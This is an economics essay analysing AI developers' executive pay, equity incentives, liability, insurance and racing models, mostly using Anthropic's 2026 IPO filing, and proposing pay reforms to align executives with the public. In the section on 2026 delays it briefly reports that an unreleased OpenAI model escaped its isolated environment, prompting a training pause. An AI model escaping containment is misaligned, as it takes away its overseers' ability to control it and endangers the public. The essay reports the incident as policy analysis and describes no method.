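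Rao's total is low because he received his main award, options with an exercise price of $1.30, when he joined in 2024. The Straits Times reports 1.4 million options and Financial Express reports 14 million. Anthropic's other disclosures support the larger figure. Rao exercised 76,980 options in 2025, and at the end of the year he could exercise another 5,756,350 but not yet the remaining 8,166,670. These add up to exactly 14 million. The smaller figure may be the number before Anthropic's ten-for-one share split in September 2026, which Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* mentions. At the offer price, the whole grant is worth about $1.1 billion.

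Since June 2025, Anthropic has also promised each of the Amodeis 4.6 million RSUs, worth about $384 million at the offer price. The RSUs could not vest until the registration statement for the share sale took effect. Private companies often add a condition like this so that employees don't owe tax on shares they can't yet sell. But it meant that any delay to the listing would also delay this pay. Now that Anthropic is listed, the Amodeis mainly have to stay in their jobs for the RSUs to vest.

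The listing is the only performance condition described in press accounts of the prospectus, and none of them mentions an award that depends on safety. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*, the company's stated aims for executive pay are to keep its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. Yet Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company, as a public benefit corporation, has to balance shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Those affected include many third parties, but no reported part of executives' pay depends on what happens to them.

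The company can claw back pay after correcting its accounts, but the reported policy doesn't cover harm the company causes. Executives are not allowed to hedge their shares or pledge them as security for a loan, so they can't protect themselves against a fall in the share price.

### What a 1% rise is worth

Annual pay is a tiny part of the founders' incentives. According to a second Financial Express article, on insiders' holdings, Dario Amodei held 240.6 million shares before the offering, including a few million options and RSUs, and sold 3.4 million in it. His remaining 237.3 million are worth about $19.7 billion at the offer price. His delta, the gain from a 1% rise in the share price, is about $197 million. That is more than 140 times his salary and about eleven times everything Anthropic paid him in 2025. The other six founders have similar holdings.

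Such a large stake can make its owner more careful with the company than other shareholders would like. Suppose a founder has $19.7 billion in shares and $280 million in other wealth, roughly the pre-tax amount each founder received in the offering. She has the logarithmic utility used earlier and can launch a product that will either raise the company's value by 20% or ruin it. She would launch only if the chance of ruin were below about 4%, while a shareholder who cares only about the average outcome would accept a chance of up to about 17%.

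But she is being careful with her shares. Because of limited liability, both limits would be the same whether the failure hurt nobody outside the company or caused trillions of dollars in damage.

Severance pay hardly affects this calculation. If the board dismisses either of the Amodeis without cause, the company owes 24 months' salary ($2.76 million), health cover and an extra year of vesting on some awards. A 0.014% rise in the share price adds about as much to the value of Dario Amodei's holding as the salary payment would give him.

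### Few options, but large commitments

Vega, the gain from a one-percentage-point rise in volatility, is small for Anthropic's founders, who hold mainly ordinary shares and a few options with exercise prices far below the share price. Since June 2025, Dario Amodei has received 992,500 options with an exercise price of $2.38 and 1,431,490 with an exercise price of $17.66. Their combined vega is about $0.2 million under the Black-Scholes formula, assuming that they last ten years from the grant, the shares have a volatility of 60% and the interest rate is 4%. New ten-year options over 237.3 million shares, with an exercise price of $83, would have a vega of about $127 million.

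Rao holds mostly options, but the share price is so far above their exercise price that they behave like shares too. His 2024 grant gains or loses about $11.6 million when the share price moves by 1%, and its value barely changes with the stock's volatility.

Studies of chief executives with a high vega may have more bearing on Anthropic than it would seem from these figures, because the usual calculation leaves out anything the company owes. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing and has $131 billion in funds, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its debt is only $6.2 billion.

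A fixed commitment to buy computing power works like debt if the company has to pay whether or not it finds customers. The suppliers' claim then comes before the shareholders', so the shares resemble an option on the business, as they do when a company borrows.

We can estimate the effect roughly by treating the commitments as a single payment of $800 billion due in five years, and assuming an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 50% for the value of the business. Shares worth $1.5 trillion then imply a business worth about $2.06 trillion before it pays for the computing. A 10% fall in the value of the business would reduce the value of the shares by about 13%. If the volatility rose by one percentage point, about $5.2 billion would move from suppliers to shareholders. Dario Amodei owns about 1.3% of the company, so he would gain nearly $70 million, around 300 times the vega of his options.

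This calculation probably exaggerates the effect. Anthropic will pay over many years for computing that it can use or perhaps resell, and it may be able to cancel some contracts. But a collapse in demand for AI would also lower the price of computing, so Anthropic would recover less from reselling it when it most needed the money.

The commitments also make delay expensive. Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to $80 billion a year. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $67 billion. The company therefore needs to grow, and if it holds a product back for a few more months of testing, it must keep paying for computing while earning less from it. Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at companies with more debt, and a large computing bill could put similar pressure on safety at an AI developer, regardless of the terms of its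 executives' contracts.

### Money promised to charity

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price.

If Dario Amodei gives away 80% of his holding, he will keep about $3.9 billion, and a 1% rise in the share price will still be worth $39 million to him, or 28 times his salary. He may also want the price to rise so that the charities receive more, in which case the pledge only slightly weakens his incentive.

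The pledge could even lead a founder to take more risk. A second billion dollars adds little to a billionaire's own life, but it might buy a charity nearly as many vaccines as the first. A founder who thought of her whole holding as money for charity, and believed that every dollar would do equal good, would care only about the average payoff. She would accept the shareholders' 17% chance of ruin instead of 4%. But people who give away most of their wealth may also care more than most about strangers whom their company could harm. The pledge is some evidence of the founders' values, but it doesn't make them bear outsiders' losses.

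### Who sets the pay

The board approved the awards made in February 2026. After the listing, a compensation committee oversees executives' pay, with advice from a consulting firm. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the committee. He also sits on the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so he is well placed to bring safety into pay decisions if the directors want that.

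The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board and has chosen most of the directors. A third Financial Express article reports that the trustees are paid $400,000 a year in cash, with $25,000 more for the chair. They aren't allowed to own Anthropic shares, and their pay can't depend on its profits, so they gain nothing financially from a higher share price.

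The directors they elect do gain when the share price rises. From 2027, each outside director will receive $325,000 a year in RSUs and $100,000 in cash. Narasimhan already holds 176,050 shares, worth $14.6 million at the offer price. A 1% rise from that price would add $146,000 to their value, slightly more than the $130,000 in cash he would receive each year as a director and committee chair.

A planned charitable fund also complicates the trustees' independence. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into the fund, and the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, will be one of the fund's first managers. He won't profit personally, but the fund will have more to give away if the share price rises. At the offer price, the 5% is worth about $75 billion.

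The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It has to act through the directors it elects. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

Ordinary shareholders have even less say, because a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most questions put to shareholders, which would include an advisory vote on pay. The special share pays no dividend, so it doesn't add to anyone's delta. But it may encourage the founders to keep some of their ordinary shares, because their control lasts only while at least three of the seven keep a minimum number, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which appeared before the filing. Keeping shares exposes the founders to some later losses, as deferred pay would,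 but only to losses that lower the share price.

### SpaceX, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, paid Elon Musk $54,080 as chief executive in 2025. It has also promised him shares with extra votes if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars.

Such an award is convex, like an option. Suppose that the Mars settlement already existed and SpaceX was worth $6 trillion. A gamble with equal chances of leaving the company worth $7.5 trillion or $4 trillion would lower its expected value to $5.75 trillion, but give Musk a 50% chance of collecting the award. The gamble would make him richer on average only if the award was large enough to outweigh his average loss on the shares he already owned. Neither of the award's reported conditions concerns the safety of AI models, but the award probably has little effect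 on decisions about those models today, because a million people living on Mars is such a distant prospect.

Alphabet, which owns Google, reported pay of $10.9 million for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in 2025, and $8.8 million of that was for his security. American companies must also publish a figure called "compensation actually paid", which includes changes in the value of shares that have not yet vested. For Pichai it was $213.9 million.

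Mark Zuckerberg cut his salary at Meta to $1 a year in 2013, and his financial incentive comes from the large stake he has held since founding the company. Microsoft pays Satya Nadella mostly in shares and ties a small part of his bonus to cybersecurity.

These companies also earn much of their money from advertising, software and other businesses. A successful AI model therefore raises their share prices by a smaller percentage than it would at a company that sells only AI, and an accident that ruined the AI business might leave most of the company intact. Relative to what they own, their executives have less to gain from an AI gamble than Anthropic's founders do. The companies' shareholders also have more left to lose when victims sue.

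### Sam Altman's years without shares

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is an exception. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company and that it paid him enough for health insurance. He received no stake when OpenAI reorganised itself as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. It is less clear whether he has received one since, because OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed its shares, and private companies don't have to publish their executives' holdings.

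OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and raised more and more money to build larger models, so Altman evidently didn't need shares in the company to run it ambitiously. If pay were the main reason that AI companies hurry, one might have expected OpenAI to be the most cautious of them during those years. Influence, reputation and a belief that the technology would do enormous good are all plausible motives, and delta doesn't measure any of them.

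Altman's case is limited evidence, though, because he had investments in other companies that could gain from OpenAI's success. He was a large shareholder in the discussion site Reddit, for example, when it agreed to supply content to OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's investors and most of his colleagues also stood to gain from its growth, and he needed their support. We can't tell how he would have behaved with a stake like Dario Amodei's. His years without one show that removing an executive's shares doesn't guarantee caution, but they don't show that shares make no difference.

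### Researchers and other employees

Employees below the chief executive also make decisions about safety. Researchers choose which tests to run and how to describe the results, and engineers decide whether a strange result is worth reporting. Many of these employees now own shares worth more than they could save from their salaries in decades.

OpenAI's stock-based pay came to $4.4 billion in one year, more than five times the previous year's total, according to Muppidi and Mascarenhas in *AI Investors' Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire*. Protos reported that Anthropic's board approved about 91 million restricted stock units, worth $5.8 billion, after June 2026.

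Suppose a researcher owns shares worth $5 million and finds a flaw in a model about to go on sale. If she reports it, the company will delay the launch and the share price will fall by 2%, which costs her $100,000. If she says nothing, there is a 1% chance of an accident that halves the price, which costs her $25,000 on average. Her shares therefore give her a reason to stay silent, and neither figure includes the harm to outsiders. If she had a salary and no shares, she would lose no money from the delay.

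Different numbers could easily reverse this result. If the chance of an accident were 5%, silence would cost her $125,000 on average, and she would do better to speak up. Employees with nearly all their wealth in one company have good reason to fear a disaster that would destroy it. As with executives, the problem arises when an accident is unlikely or would hurt other people far more than the company.

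Employees' incentives also depend on when they can sell their shares. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 Anthropic let staff with at least two years' service sell back up to 20% of their shares, to a limit of $2 million each. An employee with $2 million in the bank can more easily risk displeasing her employer. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so for some months after the listing they have a particular reason to dislike bad news.

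Anthropic seems to recognise the danger. It has begun asking job candidates what they would do if its shares fell to zero, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). It also matches some employees' gifts of shares to charity, which cost it $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The interview question may keep out a few people who care mainly about money, but it can't show how someone will behave a few years later, when she owns $5 million in shares and must decide whether to delay a launch.

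Employees can also put pressure on a board together. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and his departure put that sale in doubt. Many of them also admired him or thought the directors had explained themselves badly, so they might have threatened to leave even without the sale. Still, a board that wants to slow an AI company down may have to persuade hundreds of employees whose savings depend on the company's growth.

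## How much of the harm from AI would reach the executives who took the risk?

An executive at an AI developer loses money over a harm only if a victim traces it to the company and wins damages, the damages exceed what the company's insurers cover, and the share price falls before she sells her stock. Each step usually reduces how much of the loss reaches her.

Suppose criminals use a company's model to break into hospital computers, and the attack costs hospitals and patients $10 billion. The table shows how much of that loss would reach an executive who owns $20 billion of the company's shares, about 1.8% of its $1.1 trillion value. The chance of winning and the insurance payment are invented.

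| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Victims' loss | $10 billion |
| Average damages, if victims have a one-in-four chance of recovering everything | $2.5 billion |
| Average cost to the company, if insurers pay $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Executive's part of that cost | $36 million |

The executive bears about 0.4% of the harm. If leaving out a safeguard raised the share price by 1%, she would gain $200 million, more than five times what the attack costs her on average. Her loss would be larger if the attack also drove away customers.

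### Proof, contracts, insurance and fines

The hospitals would first have to show which model the criminals used, and the developer probably holds the best records. A court might also decide that the criminals, not the developer, caused the loss. American courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, whose maker can be liable for defects even if it wasn't careless. New EU rules that apply from December 2026 treat software as a product. They let a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but they don't cover purely financial losses.

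A developer can use a contract to limit what it owes a business customer, but the limit doesn't bind a patient who never signed the contract. Contracts can also increase what a developer owes. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, however large.

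Insurance may not cover much of the loss from an AI disaster. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Policies for smaller incidents have gaps too. Cyber insurance usually excludes bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for American businesses' general liability policies by mid-2026.

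When nobody will insure a risk, shareholders bear whatever part of the loss the company can pay, which gives them more reason to be careful. But no insurer charges the company a premium for the losses it can't pay, and outsiders have no policy to claim on once the company's money runs out. Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement was only about 0.1% of the company's value at its offer price.

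Fines would cost the executive even less. The next table is for a company with annual revenue of $67 billion, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026.

| Law | Maximum fine | Cost to the executive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | $37 million |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $18,000 |
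| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | $18,000, or $55,000 |

The two state laws mainly punish failures to publish safety plans, follow them or report serious incidents. The maximum penalty for a violation doesn't depend on how many people are harmed, and the money goes to the state instead of the victims.

Governments can do more damage to a share price by restricting sales. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff went to Washington in June 2026 to argue against an export control on its models. The company suspended access to two of its most advanced models for several weeks that summer, according to Hindustan Times. The threat of such restrictions can make executives careful about risks that officials notice, even when no victim could win a lawsuit.

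### A $5 trillion decision

Now suppose the same executive faces a decision that will either raise the company's value by 10% or, with probability *p*, cause $5 trillion of harm and make its shares worthless. Her stake is close to Dario Amodei's, and the company's value is close to the $1.14 trillion that analysts expected for Anthropic before its offering, as Hindustan Times reported. She stands to gain $2 billion or lose $20 billion. If she cares only about averages, she accepts when

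(1 − *p*) × 2 > *p* × 20,

which means when *p* is below 9.1%. Everyone together gains $110 billion or loses $5 trillion, so the decision is worthwhile only when

(1 − *p*) × 110 > *p* × 5,000,

or when *p* is below 2.2%. If the chance of disaster is 5%, she expects to gain $900 million from a decision that costs everyone together an average of $146 billion.

The 2.2% limit generously assumes that the company's whole $1.1 trillion goes to the victims. Most of a company's market value comes from the profit investors expect in future, which a disaster could destroy. Anthropic held about $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and expected about $79.4 billion from selling shares, as Hindustan Times reported. Even if it had spent none of this, it could have paid less than 4% of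 the harm. If the rest of the company's value were lost, the limit would fall to about 1.8%.

Giving the executive fewer shares would not make her more careful. An employee with $2 million in shares who stands to gain $200,000 or lose all $2 million would also accept up to a 9.1% chance of the loss. The size of the holding scales the gain and the loss equally, so it cancels out. The size matters only when she weighs her shares against something that doesn't grow with them, such as her job, her savings or her conscience.

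Other assumptions matter more. Each row of the table changes only what it describes.

| Assumption | Executive accepts below | Worthwhile for everyone below |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.1% | 2.2% |
| The company escapes liability half the time, and its shares then keep their value | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| The company never pays, and its shares keep their value | Any risk short of certainty | 2.2% |
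| Success gives users benefits worth $390 billion more than they pay | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| The same benefits are worth $1 trillion | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| The executive has logarithmic utility and $280 million in other wealth | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| The harm is $50 trillion | 9.1% | 0.2% |

The benefits to users are the best reason to doubt that AI executives take too much risk. If users gain more than $390 billion, as they might from a cure for a common cancer, an executive who thinks only of her shares is too cautious. But executives often choose between launching now and launching after more tests, and a short delay would cost users only part of the benefit. If waiting three months would cost users $20 billion, only that $20 billion should count as the benefit to them of launching now.

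Risk aversion brings the executive's limit almost exactly to the right level, but only by luck, because her limit still doesn't depend on how much harm outsiders suffer.

### Would the executives suffer too?

The common objection that executives would share in a global catastrophe, and so have every reason to prevent one, is much more convincing for some disasters than for others. Jones (2025) explains in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, $5 trillion is equivalent to 500,000 deaths, or about one person in 17,000 worldwide. An executive would very probably survive such a disaster.

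Suppose instead that the disaster would kill everyone. The same value implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, and an executive with $20 billion would surely pay more. If she would pay $1 billion, her own death adds $100 billion to the loss she considers, and the highest risk of disaster she would accept falls from 9.1% to 1.6%. Fear for her own life could therefore restrain her far more than any fine.

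It would still not restrain her enough. Counting only the lives of about 340 million Americans, the harm would be $3,400 trillion, and the decision would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 0.003%. She counts her own death in full but leaves out nearly everyone else's. (If she cares deeply about other people, her limit will be lower, but then it is her conscience that restrains her.)

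### If a rival will take the risk anyway

Fear of a shared catastrophe is also much less likely to deter executives from taking a risk if their refusal wouldn't prevent the catastrophe. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

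*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed as the number of companies grows. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

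An earlier model by one of the three, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, shows how little the careful companies matter. Each of *N* players chooses how loosely to restrain a technology, and looser restraints make winning more likely. The loosest restraints that anyone chooses determine the chance of a catastrophe, which hurts every player equally. A player who is more careful than some rival therefore reduces her chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all the players match each other, and no level of restraint is stable unless

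[(*N* − 1)/*N*²] × [*π*/(1 + *π*/*N*)] × *α* ≤ *ε*.

Here *π* is the value of winning to the most reckless player, as a multiple of the loss from a catastrophe. *α* measures how strongly an advantage in technology affects who wins, and *ε* is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when the restraints become 1% looser.

Suppose that winning is worth only half as much as avoiding a catastrophe and that *α* is 4. With two players, the left side is 0.4, so they keep loosening their restraints until a further 1% would cut the chance of survival by at least 0.4%. With ten players, they stop when it would cut that chance by about 0.17%. The race is most dangerous with two players in this model because a small advantage is more likely to decide the winner. In the later model, having more companies makes the race more dangerous. Competition weakens the fear of a shared catastrophe in both models,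 but it isn't yet clear from theory whether having fewer AI developers would help.

Polborn's result implies that if one careful developer changed its executives' pay to make winning less valuable to them, the level of risk would not change unless those executives had been the most reckless players.

Whether an executive will match a rival's risk depends heavily on whether the two companies run the same risk or separate ones. Suppose the executive who feared for her life, and had a limit of 1.6%, has a rival about to run a 3% risk of killing everyone. If the danger depends only on how far the most advanced developer goes, she adds nothing to it by going equally far, so she goes ahead for the chance of gaining $2 billion. If her project would carry a separate 3% risk, she still refuses, because joining would nearly double the danger. But if refusing also meant losing $4 billion as customers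 moved to the rival, her limit would rise to 4.9% and she would join. Real dangers probably include both kinds. For example, a flaw in a training method that every company uses is a shared risk, while the theft of one company's model is a separate one.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. If a disaster would cost the winner and the loser of the race the same amount, that cost doesn't affect whether either acts first or waits, however large it is. Making the company that deploys an unsafe system privately liable would restore the incentive to wait, but in Tan's two-player model the liability has to be at least twice one player's loss. No company could pay that after a disaster costing trillions. The model also assumes that the loser of the race gets almost nothing, whereas AI developers have so far shared a growing market.

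AI companies may be able to stop development together if they can see what their rivals are doing. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company continues as long as the next step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster. For example, it would continue if another month's work raised profits by 2% and carried a 1% risk. Once the risk is greater than the gain, each company prefers to stop if its rival does. Both then stop if each can see immediately when the other has stopped and trusts it to act rationally. If news of a halt travels too slowly, they may never stop. But even companies that coordinate perfectly count only their own lost profits, so outsiders' losses don't make them stop any sooner.

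Racing may also be a mistake even for those who race. An executive who assumes her rivals will be reckless whatever she does may be helping to make them reckless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people overestimate what the winner would gain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company that can convincingly commit to moving slowly may lead its competitors to slow down.

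### Beliefs, mission, reputation and power

All these limits depend on the executive's estimate of *p*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that developers can't reduce the risks of AI to zero but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Someone who puts *p* at 0.5% can approve the $5 trillion decision without ignoring outsiders. A large shareholding might make such a belief easier to hold, but Amodei worked on AI's risks as early as 2016, years before he owned any part of Anthropic.

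Amodei has also put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. That is well above the 9.1% at which a purely selfish shareholder would refuse the risk. But his estimate covers AI in general, and he argues that Anthropic reduces the overall risk by setting an example that other companies copy. Someone who believes this could keep building AI even if he expected to lose money. Amodei acknowledges that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the example encourages others to race too, and that Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low.

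AI leaders are well known, so reputation probably restrains them more than it did DuPont's managers, whose names barely appeared in the press. But being first also brings fame, and a leader who wants power over how the technology develops may fear coming second more than a small chance of ruin. Sam Altman pushed OpenAI ahead for years without owning shares in it, which suggests that leaders can have motives other than money.

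### The delays of 2026

Decisions to slow down could reveal more about motives, because they seem to go against executives' financial interests. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from the isolated system it was running in, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Slowing training might therefore have had some commercial advantages.

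On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He said no incident had caused the delay. The company moved dozens of engineers off improving its models' abilities and onto safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

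The shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, according to Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. On paper, that added about $1.7 billion to Amodei's holding. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the announcement may not explain the rise. But the announcement didn't frighten investors. In October, the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and Anthropic had kept releasing new products.

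Shareholders have good reasons to accept such a delay, because better security protects the company's most valuable asset from theft and avoiding an accident may prevent another government restriction. In the $5 trillion example, lowering the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth about $12 billion to shareholders and $51 billion to everyone. Executives who thought only of the share price would accept a delay that cost up to $12 billion. Accepting a delay that cost $30 billion would be much better evidence that they cared about outsiders, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the figures needed for this comparison.

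Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 is the best candidate for a delay that set a company back. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic also refused to remove safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which led to a confrontation with the US defence department. The department said in June that it had since moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune. These choices suggest that Anthropic's leaders will give up some business for their principles, although a reputation for caution may also attract customers and staff.

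Lobbying is another test of motives. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praised Amodei's proposals for legislation but said that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, which did none of what the proposals describe. Campaigning for a strict law now would answer his criticism, but it wouldn't prove that the company's leaders were acting against their financial interests, because a law that slowed every developer would spare Anthropic the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

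## Which changes to pay could align AI executives with the public?

The executive in the $5 trillion example accepts any chance of disaster below 9.1%, but the decision is worthwhile for everyone together only if the chance is below 2.2%. Her threshold is higher because her possible loss of $20 billion is only ten times her possible gain of $2 billion, while the possible loss for everyone together, $5 trillion, is about 45 times the possible gain of $110 billion. A change to her pay could lower her threshold to 2.2% by increasing her possible loss or reducing her possible gain.

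| Change | Her gain after a success | Her loss after a disaster | She accepts below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $20 billion | 9.1% |
| She also stakes her other wealth of $280 million | $2 billion | $20.3 billion | 9.0% |
| She also stakes another $71 billion | $2 billion | $91 billion | 2.2% |
| She gives up 78% of any gain | $0.44 billion | $20 billion | 2.2% |
| She gives away 80% of her shares beforehand | $0.4 billion | $4 billion | 9.1% |

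Adding to her loss fails because, like her company, she is judgment-proof and doesn't have another $71 billion to lose. The company could give her the money first and threaten to take it back, but that would cost shareholders more than 6% of the company for a single executive. Shrinking her gain only reduces what she receives if the share price rises, so it takes nothing she already has.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. This leaves a founder's limit at 9.1%, even though 80% is close to 78%, because giving away shares cuts her loss as much as her gain. A pledge to give away only future gains would lower the limit, unless she valued the charity's money as much as her own.

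The executive should keep a fraction of the gain equal to the company's value divided by the harm. With a value of $1.1 trillion and a harm of $5 trillion, that fraction is 22%. If the harm were $50 trillion, she should keep about 2%. If a success also gave users an extra $390 billion in benefits, she should keep the whole gain. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so any percentage a board wrote into a contract would suit some decisions and not others.

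### Limits on gains

OpenAI's old structure capped what investors and employees could earn and sent any excess to its non-profit parent. Microsoft and other investors accepted a cap of up to 100 times their investment, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. In late 2024, OpenAI announced plans to overhaul the structure, arguing that donations and capped profits could not cover the enormous cost of building AGI.

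Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that such caps make shareholders care more about safety. In his example, two people own equal halves of a company worth $100 million. A new safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million. An owner without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and approves. An owner with a cap of $50 million gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails, so he opposes a feature that is good for the company and the public, unless his concern for the public outweighs his loss. A cap of $500 million would have no effect on him, and a cap of $5 million would leave him indifferent.

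A fixed cap would make the executive's behaviour just as erratic. If she could never receive more than $20 billion for her shares, she would refuse even a tiny chance of disaster. If the share price then fell by a tenth, the cap would no longer affect her decision, and she would again accept up to a 9.1% chance of disaster.

Requiring executives to give up a fixed percentage of every gain avoids some of these jumps, but it also discourages useful risks. Suppose a new product has a 70% chance of raising the company's value by 10% and a 30% chance of lowering it by 10%, and can't hurt anyone outside the company. On average, the product would add $44 billion to the company's value. But an executive who keeps 22% of her gains and bears all her losses would reject it, because she would lose $292 million on average.

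A major practical advantage of these limits is that nobody has to prove that an accident happened or who caused it. The share price alone determines what the executive gives up. Their weakness is that she can still make money elsewhere. OpenAI reportedly did business, or discussed doing business, with Helion, a fusion-energy company that Altman chaired. Weiss also points out that large technology companies often invest in AI developers to get early access to the developers' technology. He cites a survey of 79 corporate investment funds in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of such strategic aims. A cap on profits would do little to slow such investors down.

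Withholding most of the gains on a company's shares would also make recruitment harder. Pay for AI engineers at start-ups rose by more than 30% in a year, according to Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, so the company would have to offer much more cash or lose people to rivals. Weiss worries that unusual structures will drive away the capital and talent that responsible development needs. A company could avoid most of these problems by limiting only the gains of its few most powerful people, but those are often founders who already own their shares, and the board can't change their property rights without their consent.

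### Trading shares for savings she could lose

The executive could avoid much of the harm to useful risk-taking by exchanging 78% of her shares for other savings that she would lose in a disaster. She would then have $4.4 billion in shares and $15.6 billion in savings. A success would bring her $0.44 billion and a disaster would still cost her $20 billion, so her limit would be a 2.2% chance of disaster. But an ordinary setback would hurt her no more than an equal success would help her. She would approve the new product because it would earn her $176 million on average.

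Nobody seems to have advocated this exchange in print for AI developers, although it applies the old idea of inside debt. The company could simply owe her the $15.6 billion. If it went bankrupt, a court would decide how much she recovered, so nobody would need to define a disaster. If the company faced a $5 trillion claim, it could pay less than 4%, and she would lose nearly everything. However, $15.6 billion is more than twice Anthropic's total debt, and her claim would be safe after any harm that the company survived.

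Alternatively, an independent trustee could hold the executive's savings in a broad mix of investments and give them to victims after a disaster. This would cover harm even if the company survived, but someone would have to decide whether the company was responsible. The executive could undo the exchange by privately buying options on her company or investing in its suppliers, so the trustee would need to know about her other investments. A founder would have to agree to sell most of her shares, pay the tax and perhaps give up some influence.

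Published proposals to use debt at AI developers are about how the company borrows. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses bonds that a company need not repay if it meets social goals, and cheap loans that turn into shares if its founders abandon their mission. The company could use the money to pay staff in cash instead of shares, and the conversion would dilute the stake of anyone who led the company away from its mission. Lenders would be hard to find, because these companies need a great deal of money and few investors will accept a lower return to hold an AI company to its promises.

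### Cancelling shares after an incident

Banks already cancel deferred pay after serious failures. AI developers could likewise cancel executives' shares after defined incidents, though this idea also seems to have no published advocate.

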